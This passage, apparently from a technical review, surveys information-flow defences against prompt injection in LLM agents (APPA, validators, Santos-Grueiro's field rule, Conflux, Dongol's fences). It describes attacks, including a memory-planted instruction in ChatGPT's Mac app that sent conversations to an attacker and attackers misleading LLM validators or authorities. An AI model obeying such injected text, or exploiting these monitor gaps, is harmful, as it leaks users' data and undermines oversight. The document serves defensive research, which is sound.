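APPA checks both the context's label before a call and the label it would have afterward. Suppose one tool both opens the salary file and emails it to an auditor. The context is public before the call, so checking only that label would allow the email. APPA adds the file's label first and blocks the call if the auditor is not allowed to read the file.

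To read a stranger's mail, an APPA agent can start a temporary copy of the conversation that may return only certain kinds of answer, such as "yes" or "no". This limits how much information the mail can pass to the original conversation but doesn't make the answer true. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that an injected instruction can still make the copy return a false "yes", and that the system's owner must decide whether to trust the answer.

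They prove that a call that fails a check on release goes ahead only if an authority has approved that exact call within its limit. They describe this as a guarantee of authorised and audited release, not of general noninterference. It is also weaker than robustness, because an attacker may influence the authority's decision. For example, an attacker could mislead a language model acting as the authority into approving anything within its limit.

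Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 tests on a security benchmark and a set of office tasks, neither of them AgentDojo. Task completion with APPA ranged from 64.2% to 91%, and they observed no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs.

### Validators that approve too much

A language model used as a validator can perform poorly even without an attacker. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, tested the checker in their own product, which decides whether to publish an answer based on the evidence supplied. They used 900 answers that people had already marked, 302 of which contained unsupported claims. The largest version of the checker accepted 291 of these. A simpler prompt, which asked the same model only whether the evidence supported every claim, accepted 41. However, it also accepted only 66.9% of the supported answers, compared with 95.2%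 for the product's checker.

The test was about factual support, and an injected instruction may be easier or harder to spot. It is still relevant to endorsement, because an agent that trusts data once a validator accepts it will also trust data the validator accepted by mistake. Alpay and Alpay's system ties each approval to the exact text, so nobody can swap in another answer afterwards, but this doesn't help if the validator approved the wrong answer.

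### Releases that fit one field

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, considers each part of an action separately instead of asking whether a whole mail is trustworthy. When a coding agent reads a log of failed tests, the log can reasonably supply the name of the file to repair, but it should not determine which tool the agent uses or whether someone has approved the change. Likewise, the supplier's mail could fill in the delivery date in the clerk's calendar but not the list of people who can see the entry.

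In his notation, W is text that an attacker could have written, X is a protected field of an action, and D is a value that trusted code has checked and released for one particular field. The rule is

W ↛ X unless W → D → X.

A date released for the date field can't be used anywhere else. The text of an email can also be quoted in a comment, and it counts as untrusted again when another agent reads the comment.

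This is not enough for something like a database command, where the whole text determines what happens. For such actions, the system requires approval of the exact effect. It also requires separate permission to perform the action, because an attacker might otherwise trigger a harmless action repeatedly or at a bad moment. Before the action runs, a fixed program checks that the permissions for the fields, the effect and the action itself all refer to the same exact action.

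Santos-Grueiro claims only that these checks take place before each action, provided that the records of what influenced the action are complete. He explicitly does not claim noninterference for the model. The limits on who may influence a release resemble robust declassification, but he doesn't compare pairs of runs. In a test of 400 programming tasks, the agent completed 231 safely (58%), and no unauthorised field, effect or action got through. The evaluation also included 720 runs on AgentDojo.

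Quoted text must keep its label when an agent stores it in memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which an untrusted document or website planted an instruction in the app's memory of the user's preferences. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker. The app treated this memory as trusted, so storing the instruction there effectively endorsed it, although nobody had decided to do so.

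### Asking who influenced an action

The payslip task remains difficult for these systems because a mail from Bob has to cause a release. Conflux, a system by Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, handles this by tracking everyone whose information influenced an action and allowing the action only if the organisation's access rules would let each of them perform it. Bob's mail can therefore cause the agent to send him his payslip if the rules let him send it to himself. If a stranger's mail asks for the salary file, Conflux blocks the release because the stranger has no right to send the file, even though the clerk does.

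This is closer to the ownership rules of Myers and Liskov than to a ban on outside influence. It goes further than those rules because it requires authority from everyone who influenced the release, as well as from the program's user.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that their system blocks any action that would violate the permissions of anyone on the list. The proof assumes that the list is complete, which is hard to ensure when a model mixes everything it reads. They make no claim about how many tasks an agent can still complete. In their AgentDojo runs, the agent only reads data, so the runs don't test whether the system stops harmful actions.

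### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Dongol's criterion deals with intended releases in another way. He considers agents that fix a plan before reading anything untrusted, and compares each one with a reference agent. The reference agent has the same plan and the same monitor, but its model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. Let A(m, s) be what the attacker sees when the mail is m and the private data is s, and let R(m, s) be the same for the reference agent. In simplified form, an agent is relatively secure if, for any private data s₁ and s₂,

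A(m, s₁) ≠ A(m, s₂) for some mail m implies R(m′, s₁) ≠ R(m′, s₂) for some mail m′.

An injection may therefore reveal only what the attacker could have learned through the task itself. The clerk's agent violates this condition because the injected mail makes it reveal Bob's salary, whereas the reference agent answers "Tuesday is fine" to every mail.

Relative security is more lenient than robustness. In one of Dongol's examples, an assistant sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. Emails that ask for a meeting reveal the calendar and other emails reveal nothing, so a four-run test would reject the assistant. Relative security accepts it, even if an injected instruction makes it send the calendar to someone who didn't ask for a meeting, because a genuine request would have revealed the same information. It rejects an assistant that can also be made to send a password reset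 code, since no meeting request reveals that.

The main protection Dongol studies is a fence, which permanently removes the agent's tools for sending data when the agent first reads untrusted text. He proves that every plan with such a fence is relatively secure if each injection causes one tool call and neither the secrets nor the monitor's responses affect when the model follows an injection. The theorem assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

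The agent has to give up its tools before it reads the mail. If it reads the mail, opens a secret file and then gives up its tools, the model can send the file while it still has them. Giving up the tools after reading the mail but before opening the file is still too late if the agent remembers secrets from an earlier session.

Dongol checked the theory and 25 example agents in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. He doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every action as it goes along, or attacks that cause harm without leaking anything, such as the false payment that defeated the LLMbda agent.

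A fence stops the clerk's agent from forwarding the salary file after it reads the supplier's mail, but it also stops the agent from telling the supplier that Tuesday is fine. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't reply either. Dongol points out that a monitor that blocks every action is also relatively secure, so someone has to check separately that the agent still does its job.
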